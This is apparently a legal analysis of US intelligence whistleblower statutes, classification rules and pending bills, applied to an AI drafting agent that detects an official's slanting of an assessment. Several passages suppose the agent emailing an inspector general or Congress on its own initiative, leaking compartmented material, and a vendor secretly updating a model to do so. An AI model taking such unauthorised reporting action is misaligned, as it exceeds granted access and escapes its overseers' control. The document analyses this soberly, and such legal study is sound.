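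Section 306 of the bill removes the employee's need for direction if the director stays silent, but it gives inspectors general no new duty. In its August report on the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee nonetheless describes the section as requiring inspectors general to provide the guidance within seven days. A court or agency lawyer should follow the bill's text, but the mismatch could cause confusion.

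Section 306 leaves some gaps:

- It doesn't amend section 416 of title 5, so an employee who complained to, say, the National Security Agency's inspector general would get no seven-day limit. That employee could avoid the problem by going to the IC IG instead.
- A DNI could respond on the seventh day with direction that is nearly useless, such as an instruction to wait for a further review.
- An employee who proceeds without direction would still need a safe way to deliver the information, and the bill doesn't provide one.

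The last gap is probably manageable because both committees have secure rooms and cleared staff. The risk of useless direction is more serious, and Congress could reduce it by limiting the direction to the time, place and manner of contact.

Section 306 is not yet law. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026 and placed it on the Senate's calendar. Congress often enacts intelligence bills as part of the annual defense bill, so section 306 could become law that way. If it isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

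### Who controls classified information

The argument over deadlines stems from a constitutional dispute that the 1998 act avoided settling. The Justice Department says the President ultimately decides who may see classified information, including in Congress. Congress says it has its own right to learn about wrongdoing in the agencies it funds and oversees.

The Office of Legal Counsel set out the President's side in *Access to Classified Information* (1996). Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, had told a member of the House intelligence committee about the CIA's links to a Guatemalan officer implicated in killings. The office concluded that Congress could not constitutionally give lower-ranking officials a right to pass classified information to its members without official authorization. It reasoned that the President controls such information because he is commander in chief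 and conducts foreign relations, and that he would lose that control if subordinates could release secrets on their own judgment. The main judicial support is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), where the Supreme Court said that the President's authority over such information comes primarily from the Constitution and doesn't depend on Congress.

In March 1998, the Senate voted 93 to 1 for a bill that would have told employees they could lawfully take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. The Justice Department, relying on its 1996 view, testified that the bill was unconstitutional. The eventual act took the milder House approach, in which complaints pass through an inspector general and the agency head. Congress still included a finding that no law required employees to get prior authorization before telling the intelligence committees about wrongdoing. When President Clinton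 signed the act, he said it did not limit his constitutional authority to control such disclosures.

The office's 2019 opinion on urgent concerns mostly interpreted the statute and didn't need to settle the constitutional dispute. It had a similar practical effect, though, because it left the executive branch free to decide whether the committees saw a complaint about the President.

The best-known statute supporting employees' direct communication with Congress is section 7211 of title 5, which dates from 1912. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and Taft had forbidden federal employees to approach Congress except through their superiors. Congress responded by declaring that employees' right to petition it or furnish information to its committees "may not be interfered with or denied". The section has no exception for classified information. It sets no penalty for violations, but Congress regularly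 forbids agencies to pay the salary of an official who stops an employee from communicating with Congress.

The Justice Department would say that such a general law shouldn't be read to override the President's control of secrets. Supporters of Congress can answer that *Egan* concerned one worker's security clearance, not a committee's right to information, and that the opinion left room for Congress to legislate. Congress has also long made rules about secrets. Atomic energy laws have governed information on nuclear weapons since 1946, and the National Security Act requires the DNI to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed".

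The Supreme Court left a related constitutional dispute undecided in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989). Congress had barred the use of funds to enforce secrecy agreements that obstructed employees' communications with its members, and a district judge had held the funding ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling and told the judge to try to resolve the case without deciding the constitutional issue.

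The President has a strong claim to set security conditions, but his claim to keep evidence of wrongdoing from committees that routinely handle top secret material seems much weaker, at least when the evidence doesn't involve his own confidential communications. Section 306 would fall on the safer side of this line, because a DNI who wanted to keep control would only have to answer within a week. A president might still issue a signing statement like Clinton's.

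### Could the AI agent message a committee today?

Suppose the analyst in the running case complains about the senior official's edit, and the inspector general can't tell within 14 days whether the official acted honestly. The analyst can then give notice, obtain security direction, and show the committees the complaint and the agent's log as the direction allows. The direction would have to address the three compartments because some committee staff may not have access to all of them. It would help if the analyst had written a short narrative without compartmented details, as the 2025 complainant's lawyers say their client did.

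The agent has no right to contact the committees directly. Section 3033 gives that right to an employee, and the agent almost certainly isn't one. Giving the agent an email connection to Congress wouldn't change that. The agent also couldn't meet the conditions by copying the procedure, for instance by emailing the inspector general, waiting 14 days and then requesting direction. The DNI would have no duty to answer, and if the DNI didn't, section 306 as drafted would let only "the employee" contact the committees directly.

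The narrower right to mention that a complaint exists belongs to an "individual" who has submitted one, so it doesn't cover an AI agent either. A message containing only a date and a file number would do less damage than one containing the assessment, but nobody with authority would have decided to send it. Section 7211 likewise protects "employees," so an agency that blocks its AI agent from emailing Congress isn't violating the agent's rights. It might be violating the analyst's rights if the analyst had written the message and was only using the agent to send it.

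If a machine report reached a committee anyway, members could follow it up, just as an inspector general could. They could question the DNI or ask the inspector general to look into it, but that wouldn't make the transmission lawful.

### Could Congress require a machine channel?

Congress could pass a statute requiring agencies to send certain AI flags, such as those from an approved alert function, to the intelligence committees. This would be a reporting requirement for the agency, like many that Congress already imposes, so the statute wouldn't need to make the AI agent an employee or give it any rights.

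The constitutional objection from 1996 would apply less directly to a machine channel. The Office of Legal Counsel was worried about subordinates deciding to release secrets. Here, Congress would decide by law what the committees receive, and the agent would apply the rule. If the agent could instead choose what Congress should know, the objection would be stronger than it was in Nuccio's case, because the President would lose control to software that no one could hold responsible.

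The executive branch would have other objections. An automatic feed would give the President no chance to review a message for privilege before it was sent. Drafts of assessments also record internal deliberations, which presidents of both parties have tried to protect. The existing duty to keep the committees informed is qualified to protect sensitive sources and methods, and a live feed would make that protection difficult.

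A channel with a delay would therefore be easier to defend. The agent's flags could go to the IC IG, whose staff would discard the obvious false alarms. The DNI would then have seven days to give directions for delivering the rest. If the DNI gave none, the inspector general would take those flags to the committees' secure rooms. This would use the default in section 306 but leave a person in charge of each transfer. The committees would also not have to read about every deleted paragraph.

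S. 4615 contains nothing like this. Section 703 would have the DNI issue guidance on agentic AI, and section 705 would require reports to the committees on novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them. Those reports would at least give the committees a chance to ask what a new drafting agent does when it detects slanting.

### After the November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*). Himes will become chairman of the House committee in January, and a Democrat will presumably chair the Senate committee too. Himes plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves to avoid retaliation, according to the Reuters interview in The Jerusalem Post. He said he had reviewed an official survey showing that the intelligence workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025.

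The election doesn't change the conditions for direct contact. President Trump could veto a bill to change them, and the Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. But a committee's majority can hold hearings, summon officials and issue subpoenas, whereas in February Himes and Warner, as minority members, could do little more than write to Gabbard and publish the letter. A majority could ask the current DNI, Jay Clayton, whether the 2025 complainant ever received security direction and, if not, why. It could also demand the underlying intelligence report, though a subpoena might lead to another claim of privilege and a long court case.

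The new majority would not need to pass a law to learn what AI agents have been flagging. The National Security Act requires the DNI to give the intelligence committees the information they request on intelligence activities, subject to the qualification about sensitive sources and methods. A committee could ask for a list of every case in the past year in which an agency's drafting software flagged a change to a confidence level. Clayton might refuse or send a redacted list. Members would also have to avoid treating each flag as proof of politicization, which may be hard for a committee that has already announced what it is looking for.

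## Classified information, compartments and authorized disclosure

The reporting statutes determine who may complain and to whom, but separate rules determine who may see the intelligence that a complaint discusses. An inspector general can be authorized to investigate a slanted assessment that the employee who opens the office's mail is not allowed to read. An AI drafting agent could easily break these rules because it can often read more than the people it writes to.

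### The tests for access

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, governs most classified information. To see a classified document, a person needs a favourable eligibility decision (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires this particular information for an authorized government task. An analyst with a top secret clearance who works on Latin America can't browse the files on Iran's missiles.

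To gain access to a compartment, a person must also be approved by whoever controls it, then receive a briefing and sign a further agreement. Suppose the three compartments in the running case are A, B and C, and the IC IG's intake officer, who reads incoming complaints, has access only to A and B. The officer can't read a report from C, even with the highest clearance and an excellent reason to look into the assessment.

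An AI agent can't undergo a background investigation or sign a nondisclosure agreement. Instead, the agency approves the computer system, and the system checks the permissions of the account making each request. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the intelligence community's directive on AI, likewise requires AI to run on technology approved for the classification of the data involved, but has no procedure for clearing the AI itself.

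An agency can give the agent the same permissions as the analyst using it, so it can open only the files the analyst can. Or it can give the agent its own account, with access to everything its work might require. That account lets the agent find relevant reports the analyst doesn't know about, but the agent may also show material from compartment C to an analyst who has access only to A and B. Computer scientists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide permissions does something for a user that the user couldn't have done directly.

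Giving the agent the analyst's permissions is safer, but this limits only what the agent can read, not where it can send it. The government's standard nondisclosure agreement requires human employees to verify that a recipient is authorized before they pass on classified information. An agent that can use the analyst's email account hasn't signed that agreement, so engineers have to build the check into the system.

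The intelligence community hasn't solved this problem. Its chief information officer, Doug Cossa, told a conference in August 2026 that agencies had gone from granting as little access as possible to giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently", according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). He said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies. His office planned to start testing identity tools that autumn.

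### When a summary is more sensitive than its sources

Anyone who restates classified information in a new document must carry over the sources' markings. The executive order calls this derivative classification, and it accounts for nearly all of a drafting agent's output.

Copying the markings isn't always enough. Suppose a report in B gives the date of a meeting at a weapons institute and lists who attended, and a report in C describes what one official said there. Someone who read both could infer that the source of the second report was probably in the room, and the foreign government could then narrow down who it was. A summary that combined them would be more dangerous than either report. The executive order addresses this problem, known as aggregation or compilation, even for items that are unclassified on their own. In its directive, ODNI tells officials to consider it when they classify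 an AI system's output.

Even a warning about editing can reveal classified information. If the agent writes that an official removed the only report contradicting the main judgment, the reader learns that the United States has a source that contradicts that judgment. If the warning also carries a marking for C, the reader has a clue to what kind of source it is.

Someone must therefore decide how to mark the agent's text. Under the executive order, whoever applies a derivative marking must be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier, and must take training at least every two years. An agent could suggest a marking, perhaps more consistently than a tired analyst would. But the order was written on the assumption that a person would answer for the choice, and no person has chosen the marking in a machine's report.

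The directive sets a default rule for AI that could reasonably reveal or recreate the classified data it has been exposed to. The AI's output takes the highest classification and most restrictive markings of all that data, although staff may apply different markings if existing classification guidance supports them. A drafting agent is almost certainly covered, because its job is to restate intelligence. By default, everything it writes would carry the markings for A, B and C, even a message that said only "please call the records office", and the intake officer couldn't open it.

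It isn't clear how much "exposed" covers. The default might cover everything the agent has ever read if it keeps a memory between sessions, or only the current session if the agency wipes its memory each time.

The default is sensible for security, but it would also suit an official who wanted to suppress a complaint. The executive order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. That rule wouldn't help much here, because the markings would apply automatically, whatever the official wanted.

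### What section 416(i) authorizes

In December 2024, Congress added a subsection on authorized disclosures to section 416 of title 5. In the text on PolicyRisk, section 416(i) allows "an individual" to disclose classified information to the inspector general of an intelligence element, in accordance with the applicable security standards and procedures. If the individual lacked the clearance or authority to access the information when they disclosed it, but otherwise followed the security rules, the law still treats the disclosure as authorized. It doesn't violate their nondisclosure agreement, the rules under Executive Order 13526, or "any other provision of law" on the unauthorized disclosure of national security information. That last phrase seems broad enough to include the Espionage Act's ban on passing on defense secrets.

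Suppose the analyst has no access to C, but the AI agent does through its own account and quotes the deleted report in its warning. To complain, the analyst would have to repeat something they should never have seen. Section 416(i) lets them repeat it to an inspector general.

The analyst would still have to follow the rules on storing, handling and disseminating the information, including those on removing or keeping classified material, which section 416(i) expressly preserves. They couldn't take a printout home, keep a copy for their own protection or ask a colleague without access to C for advice. They should use an approved system or ask the inspector general's office for a secure meeting. The subsection also covers only disclosures to inspectors general, so an employee who wants to contact the intelligence committees directly still needs security direction.

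The subsection excuses the sender's lack of access but doesn't mention the recipient's. A disclosure must "otherwise" follow the security rules, which require the recipient to be authorized. A complainant could argue that Congress permitted disclosure "to an Inspector General", who has a legal right to the agency's records, and that the intake officer works for the inspector general. But an office's right to a record doesn't give every employee access to every compartment. On the more cautious reading, section 416(i) wouldn't excuse even a human analyst who sent material from C to this intake officer.

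"Individual" presumably means a human being here, as the Supreme Court held it did in the torture case. The subsection therefore excludes the AI agent and the vendor as a company, but not the vendor's engineer. The word isn't limited to employees, so a subcontractor's engineer who might not qualify for the urgent-concern procedure could still make an authorized disclosure.

An official who has approved an alert function might claim to be the individual who discloses information through the agent. The claim has some merit, since people disclose things through software whenever they send an email. It is fairly strong if the function sends fixed types of information to a named investigator with access to all three compartments. If the agent writes the message and picks the recipient, the claim is much weaker, because the official can hardly have followed the security rules for a disclosure without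 knowing what it would contain or who would receive it.

A message that falls outside section 416(i) isn't automatically unlawful. The executive order defines an unauthorized disclosure as a communication or transfer of classified information to an unauthorized recipient. If the agent sends its message over an approved system to an investigator who has access to A, B and C and is responsible for such complaints, the message may not be an unauthorized disclosure. The agent may still have broken the agency's own rules about what the agent can send.

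### Where the breach occurs

Suppose the contrary report came from C, and the agent emails the IC IG's hotline a full account of the official's edit, quoting the report. Reading the three compartments is not a breach if the agency approved that access. Writing the account is not a breach either, as long as the text stays on a system approved for C and only people with access to C can open it.

The agent commits the breach by sending the message. If the hotline's mailbox is on a system that isn't approved for C, the breach occurs when the message arrives, even if nobody reads it. If the system is approved but the intake officer has no access to C, the breach probably occurs when the message reaches the officer's inbox, because a breach is defined by the transfer of the information. Opening the message makes the damage worse, and forwarding it to a colleague could cause another breach.

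The officer did nothing wrong by receiving the message, but must now stop reading, secure it and tell security staff, who will isolate it and look for copies. If they are careless, they may also delete the only copy the inspector general has.

A better network would block the message. Breaking Defense reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said at the conference where Cossa spoke that enforcing need-to-know restrictions on the data itself could limit the damage from one person's mistake. The same controls should limit an agent's mistakes. But if the network blocked the message silently, the inspector general might never learn that the agent had tried to send one. The system should at least record the attempt where the inspector general can see it.

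### A full report or a bare notice

The agent could instead send a notice saying only that there is a concern about an intelligence assessment, that the agency's records office holds the record as session 4417, and that reading it requires access to A, B and C. The notice would leave out the country, the judgment, the official and the edit.

For an investigator with access to all three compartments, the full report is far better. It shows what changed and who ordered the change, so the investigator can judge how serious the matter is and request the earlier drafts before anyone deletes them. If the report goes to someone without access to compartment C, the investigator may lose days or weeks while the leak is cleaned up. The agency will also want to discuss the leak before the assessment, which helps the official.

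The bare notice protects C but gives the investigator very little information. The missing text could be the only contrary report or a duplicated footnote. An office with several hundred such notices would have no good way to decide which to read first. For each one, it would have to find a colleague with access to C or request access from whoever controls the compartment, which may be the agency under investigation. It would then have to ask the records office for the session, which would alert the agency to the inquiry, and the log could disappear before the investigator obtained it.

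Even the bare notice carries some risk of disclosure. The names of some compartments are classified, so the notice might have to refer to "one further compartment" and give an office to contact. Notices can also reveal more together than they do individually. If 20 arrive in a week from the agent on one regional desk, the intake officer can guess that a major assessment is under way there.

The default marking rule is a more immediate obstacle, because the intake officer couldn't open a notice the agent had written until a person had marked it at a lower level. The agency could avoid this by having staff write the notice and approve its marking in advance. The agent would then only trigger the notice, and ordinary software would fill in the session number. This would also stop a faulty or manipulated agent from adding a detail from C.

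The best arrangement is probably to send the notice to the intake officer and simultaneously store a locked copy of the full record that only a named investigator with access to all three compartments can open. Nobody could quietly delete the evidence, and the intake officer would see nothing from compartment C. But the inspector general would need at least one investigator with access to every compartment the agent uses, and the people who control compartments don't like giving more people access.

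An analyst who adopts the agent's warning can split the complaint in a similar way, leaving the compartmented details out of the first submission as the 2025 complainant did. Confirming the intention to tell Congress starts the 14-day period, so the analyst would be wise to wait to do so until the office has found someone who can read the evidence. Otherwise, the inspector general may have to rule on the complaint's credibility without having seen the deleted report.

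### Who could be liable

The main criminal law is the Espionage Act of 1917. Under section 793 of title 18, anyone who wilfully communicates national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it can face up to ten years in prison. It also punishes people entrusted with such information who, through gross negligence, let it be removed from its proper place or delivered in violation of their trust, though prosecutors have rarely used that clause.

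If the agent emailed the intake officer on its own, the analyst didn't wilfully communicate anything. The analyst would be at greater legal risk if they had told the agent to send the material, knowing that the officer had no access to C. Even then, a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general's office was a crime, and the defense would cite section 416(i).

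Administrative penalties are much more likely. The executive order allows agencies to punish negligent disclosures as well as wilful ones, with penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. An agency can also revoke the person's access to classified information, which usually ends an intelligence career. An analyst who left the agent running with email access, against instructions, could face these penalties.

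The official who approved the agent's connection may be more likely to be held accountable than the analyst. Approving a function that can send compartmented material to any mailbox, without a check on who reads it, looks negligent. Under ODNI's directive, intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for outcomes derived from the use of AI, and each agency must have a process for identifying who is accountable when an AI system produces something unexpected. The official would have a reasonable defense if they approved the function in good faith after proper testing.

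The vendor could in theory commit a crime under section 793. The section applies to "whoever" does the forbidden act, and the Dictionary Act defines that word to include companies. But a fault in a model isn't wilful, so a prosecutor would normally need evidence against the vendor's employees. The vendor is more likely to lose its contract. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June, requires AI used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable". It also tells agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with these policies. One email wouldn't be a pattern, but a vendor that kept secretly updating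 its model to contact inspectors general would risk losing its contract.

The agent can't be liable, because software isn't a legal person and a court can't fine or imprison it. But under section 2 of title 18, someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had. An official who used the agent to send secrets to a journalist would be as liable as one who sent them personally.

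The difficult case is a breach that nobody intended and that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented. Then there may be no one to punish, and the agency can only repair the AI agent or remove it. That seems acceptable, since the same is true of other equipment failures. But the agency may blame the analyst who happened to be logged in.

Section 808 of the Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615, would remove the time limit for prosecuting certain espionage offenses, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

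### The current directive on AI

Avril Haines, then the DNI, signed the directive on AI, ICD 505, on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and ODNI later made technical amendments. The directive doesn't address agents separately, but it requires every agency to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI to its chief AI officer and to oversight offices. An analyst could reasonably describe an official's order to inflate a confidence level as misuse of the drafting agent, and could then report it through those procedures too.

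ICD 505 is probably still in force, though part of its section on risk seems to refer to rules that no longer apply. The directive requires agencies to manage AI risks under a framework based on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", but it didn't mention ICD 505, which rests on statutes and Executive Order 12333. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes ICD 505. The directive's provisions on classification and marking don't depend on the rescinded memorandum.

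Those provisions may change too. The June memorandum called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by early September, and the intelligence agencies must then update their own rules. ODNI was already working on a policy framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The executive branch could therefore settle how agents handle compartments before Congress does.

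### What section 703 would add

The DNI already has a legal duty to maintain policies on how the intelligence community buys, builds and uses AI, as set out in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*. Section 703 of S. 4615 would extend that duty to agentic AI systems. The section's definition of these systems excludes software that only gives a person information or advice to act on, but it would cover the agent in the running case.

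The Senate Intelligence Committee's text would require the DNI, within a year of enactment, to review whether the intelligence community's systems for identifying users and controlling access are adequate for agents, including how well agents can "authenticate as non-human actors". At present, if an agent uses the analyst's account, the log may show only that the analyst opened a file or sent an email. If the agent had its own identity, an investigator could tell which of them had acted. The network could also apply different rules to each, for example by letting the agent read C but never email anything from it.

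The review must also cover the "appropriate delegation of clearance entitlements", which means giving the agent some of a person's access for a particular task. An analyst with access to A, B and C might delegate only A for a routine summary. The agent presumably couldn't receive more access than the person had. But section 703 doesn't make clear whether an agent allowed to read something may also send it to others, which is the more important question for a machine report.

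Finally, the review must consider whether the agency can trace each of the agent's actions to a cleared individual "on whose behalf" it is acting. An approved alert fits this fairly well, because the agency can trace it to the official who approved the function, but a message that nobody approved does not. Tracing that message to the analyst would make the analyst answer for something they never decided to send, and might expose them to the official they work for. Tracing it to the official, who gave the last instruction, would absurdly imply that the agent reported the official on the official's own behalf. If the DNI insisted on a responsible person for every action, an agent could never properly report anything on its own initiative.

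Section 703 wouldn't impose that requirement directly. After the review, the DNI would have to issue guidance on agents and "consider" various controls when doing so. One is a log of each agent's actions and associated inputs, which would be very useful to an inspector general. Another is a way to reverse unauthorized actions. An agency could use this to withdraw a message containing material from C before anyone read it, but could also misuse it to withdraw an embarrassing alert. The section gives inspectors general no role in deciding which messages an agency may withdraw.

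Its one firm restriction is that, until the review is complete, the DNI can't let departments outside the intelligence community use the community's information in agentic AI systems. The intelligence agencies could keep running their own agents in the meantime.

The section would also have the intelligence community's chief AI officer examine whether agencies should label intelligence that AI has generated or materially modified, and how to preserve that label as the intelligence is passed on. ICD 505 already requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, with exceptions for security. A label that survived editing would go further, since it could help an investigator distinguish the agent's words from the senior official's.

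The committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to 3 in May, but section 703, like section 306, is not yet law. Even if Congress passed it this month, the DNI would have until late 2027 to finish the review, and the guidance would come after that.

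## Whether whistleblower protection can apply

Someone can lose a promotion or a clearance for reporting a slanted assessment, even if they report it to the right office and handle the secrets in it correctly. Federal law forbids officials to retaliate in these ways against intelligence employees and contractors' staff, but it doesn't stop them from switching off an AI agent that has sent an alert. Other laws give the agent's records some protection, but they protect the people named in them less.

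### The laws on reprisal

The 1998 act created the complaint procedure but no specific protection for the people who used it. According to DeVine, President Obama issued the first such protections in 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress wrote them into statute in 2014. One statutory section now covers jobs and another covers security clearances.

Section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to take a "personnel action" against an employee in reprisal for a lawful disclosure. Personnel actions include dismissals, demotions, transfers, performance evaluations, decisions about pay and "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions". Officials also may not threaten such an action or withhold a promotion in reprisal. The section covers ODNI, the CIA, the Defense Department's four intelligence agencies and any other unit the President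 has designated as mainly doing foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work. It does not cover people in policymaking posts. Separate laws cover FBI employees and members of the armed forces.

To qualify, the employee must have told someone on the section's list, such as a supervisor, an inspector general, the DNI or a member of an intelligence committee. The employee must also "reasonably believe" that the information is evidence of a violation of a federal law, rule or regulation, or of mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. Because this list includes rule violations, as does the list of matters that the IC IG can take information about, it may cover a breach of Directive 203. Mismanagement doesn't have to be serious or flagrant, so an analyst can keep this protection even if the inspector general decides the complaint isn't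 an urgent concern.

The section doesn't define reasonable belief, but it requires the President to enforce it as consistently as possible with the general federal whistleblower law. Under that law, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by" the employee could reasonably conclude that there had been wrongdoing. An employee can meet this test and still be wrong. For example, the official in the running case might have deleted the report because its source was a fabricator. If the analyst couldn't readily have found that out, a complaint about the deletion would be mistaken but might still be reasonable.

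Section 3341(j) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to suspend, revoke or deny a security clearance or access to classified information in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. The rule also covers decisions about need to know, so removing the analyst from compartment C for such a disclosure would be illegal even if the analyst kept a top secret clearance. An employee who appeals wins if the disclosure contributed to the decision, unless the agency shows that it would have made the same decision anyway. The agency's assessment of the threat to national security gets "the utmost deference", which makes this defense easier to establish.

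The largest gap in protection concerns suspended security clearances. An employee can't appeal a suspension that the agency imposes for an investigation if it lasts no more than a year, and the agency head can extend it by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm. Few intelligence analysts can do their jobs without a clearance, so a vindictive official may be able to retaliate with a suspension alone.

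### Who enforces them

Section 3234 gives employees no express right to sue. An employee who has lost access to classified information can complain to the agency's inspector general, according to *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the inspectors general's shared website. An employee usually has 90 days to appeal a clearance decision within the agency, and can then appeal to the DNI. If the appeal succeeds, the agency must put the employee back where he or she would have been, as nearly as practicable, and can also award back pay and up to $300,000 in damages. Section 3341(j) does not allow a private lawsuit over the merits of the decision.

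An employee who has completed the agency's own process can ask the IC IG for an external review. Under section 3236 of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the IC IG may then convene a panel of three inspectors general, none of whom may review a decision by their own agency. The panel has 270 days and can only recommend a remedy. The agency head doesn't have to accept the recommendation, but must consider it and report back within 90 days. In a clearance case, the inspector general's initial fact-finding can take 180 days, so these three stages alone could last a year and a half. The procedures in ODNI's *The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Issues New* date from December 2020.

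Both sections also make an exception when the agency dismisses the employee at the same time under certain special powers, including those that let the DNI or the CIA's director dismiss someone in the interest of the United States. The agency head must notify the intelligence committees within 30 days and would have to explain the dismissal of a complainant, but the complainant would still lose the protection.

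### What an agency may do to the agent

None of these protections covers an AI agent. The agent almost certainly isn't an employee, and section 3234 defines a personnel action as something done to an employee in a position or to a contractor's employee. Some of the listed actions resemble things an agency might do to software, so a lawyer could try to argue that they apply to an AI agent.

The agent has no appointment or position to lose, even though shutting it down looks like a "termination". The agency may also have a good reason for the shutdown, such as stopping the agent from sending more compartmented material to the wrong mailbox.

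Retraining means adjusting the model so that it responds differently, for example by no longer flagging a raised confidence level. Section 3234 covers decisions about "education or training" only when the training could reasonably lead to an appointment, a promotion or a performance evaluation. Retraining a model is not training in this sense, because the agency is modifying its equipment.

An administrator could instead remove only the model's reporting function. This comes closest to a "significant change in duties". But section 3234 covers the duties of someone who holds a job, and the reporting function is a setting that the agency approved and can withdraw.

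Replacing the vendor ends its contract. The vendor might claim that the agency acted in bad faith, but that would be a contract dispute, and courts generally presume that officials act in good faith. A vendor's engineer who had reported the edit could argue that the agency cancelled the contract in retaliation for the report. Section 3234 would cover an official who told the vendor to fire the engineer, but it would be hard to prove that the agency had dropped a whole product to punish one person.

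Taking away the agent's permission to read compartment C also doesn't violate section 3341(j), because that section protects an employee's eligibility and need to know. External review panels wouldn't help either, because they hear claims from an "individual".

The same technical step can still be a reprisal if it targets a person. Suppose the official cuts off the analyst's access to the drafting agent, but no one else's, a week after the analyst complains. If the work has come to depend on the agent, the analyst could plausibly call this a significant change in working conditions.

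### Protecting the evidence

The agent's log may matter more to an investigation than the agent does. The Federal Records Act covers information recorded in any form, if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and it is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's decisions and actions. If the agency decides that the log isn't a record, the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, can overrule that decision.

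Under the Archives' regulations, drafts and working files are records if someone other than their creator received them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. The draft with the words "low confidence" seems to qualify because the official saw it and changed it, and the agent's warning to the analyst seems to qualify too.

Keeping only the finished assessment probably wouldn't be enough. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that the White House couldn't delete electronic messages just because it had printed them, since the printouts could leave out who had received a message and when. The agent's log similarly records who gave which instruction.

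The act may fail to preserve session logs. An agency may destroy records when a schedule approved by the Archivist allows it, and a schedule that treated session logs as routine system data might allow it very soon after they are created. If someone destroys records unlawfully, the agency head must tell the Archivist and ask the Attorney General to help recover them, but this remedy is less useful for erased logs than for stolen papers.

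Obstruction law is a stronger deterrent. Section 1519 of title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or conceal a record in order to impede a federal investigation or the proper handling of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and the law applies even if the investigation hasn't started. An official who learned of the alert and ordered an administrator to wipe the session to frustrate an inquiry could be guilty, but an administrator who cleared month-old sessions on the usual date without knowing about the alert would not be. Section 1505 covers obstruction of an inquiry by a congressional committee.

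An inspector general's right of access is useless if the agency has already deleted the log. The office should therefore ask the agency in writing, as soon as it receives an alert, to preserve the log, the drafts and the settings. Such a request may not bind the agency, but anyone who deleted the log afterwards would find it much harder to claim that the deletion was routine.

The request should also cover the version of the model that sent the alert. If the agency retrains the model without keeping a copy, investigators can't run the old version on the same draft. Records rules cover documents much more clearly than models, so an agency could preserve every message and still lose this evidence.

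### An analyst who doesn't check, and an engineer who sets up the alert

Suppose the analyst reads only the agent's one-line warning that "contrary evidence has been removed" and forwards it as a complaint. The draft's history, two clicks away, shows that the official only moved the evidence to an annex. The analyst could easily have checked this, so the belief that the evidence had been removed probably wasn't reasonable. If the warning had included the text before and after the edit, reading it carefully might have been enough to make the analyst's belief reasonable.

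The careless analyst has two other arguments. First, section 3234 separately protects lawful disclosures that comply with the urgent-concern procedure, and that clause doesn't mention reasonable belief. An agency could reply that a complaint about a legitimate edit never involved an urgent concern. Second, failing to open the history could be carelessness, which falls short of the wilful disregard that forfeits protection under section 3033. The agency could reply that forwarding an accusation without reading it is wilful disregard. The analyst would avoid both disputes by spending ten minutes checking the accusation first.

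The engineer who configured the alert may never have heard of the weapons assessment when the alert goes out months later, and so would have no belief about it, reasonable or not. It is also doubtful that writing a rule in March is a "disclosure of information" about an edit in September. An official who transferred the engineer in retaliation might therefore not violate section 3234.

The engineer would be safer if the inspector general had asked for the alert as part of an audit or investigation. Section 3234 protects employees who lawfully cooperate with an inspector general's inquiry, and building the tool could count as cooperation. The engineer should keep a copy of the request on an approved system. If the engineer later checks an alert and personally reports what it shows, that report is an ordinary disclosure, even though checking alerts is part of the job.

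The law may also protect people whom an official wrongly blames for a disclosure. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears many federal employees' appeals, has held that the general whistleblower law covers employees who suffer because their managers think they are whistleblowers. Because section 3234 is supposed to follow the policies under that law, the same rule may apply to intelligence employees, such as an analyst blamed for a message the agent sent from the analyst's account. But section 3234 refers to a disclosure "by the employee", and an agency could argue that this excludes an employee who disclosed nothing.

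### The vendor's employee and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Section 3234 protects an engineer at the vendor or a subcontractor who finds the official's instruction in the log. The vendor can't excuse a dismissal by saying that the agency asked for it, unless the agency had the authority to order the dismissal and left the vendor no choice. This protection matters because the general law for federal contractors' staff, section 4712 of title 41, exempts the intelligence agencies.

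The engineer has probably also signed a nondisclosure agreement with the vendor. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the only rule broken was Directive 203, the engineer might not be able to rely on that immunity. The engineer would be wise to send the inspector general the log and leave out details of how the model works.

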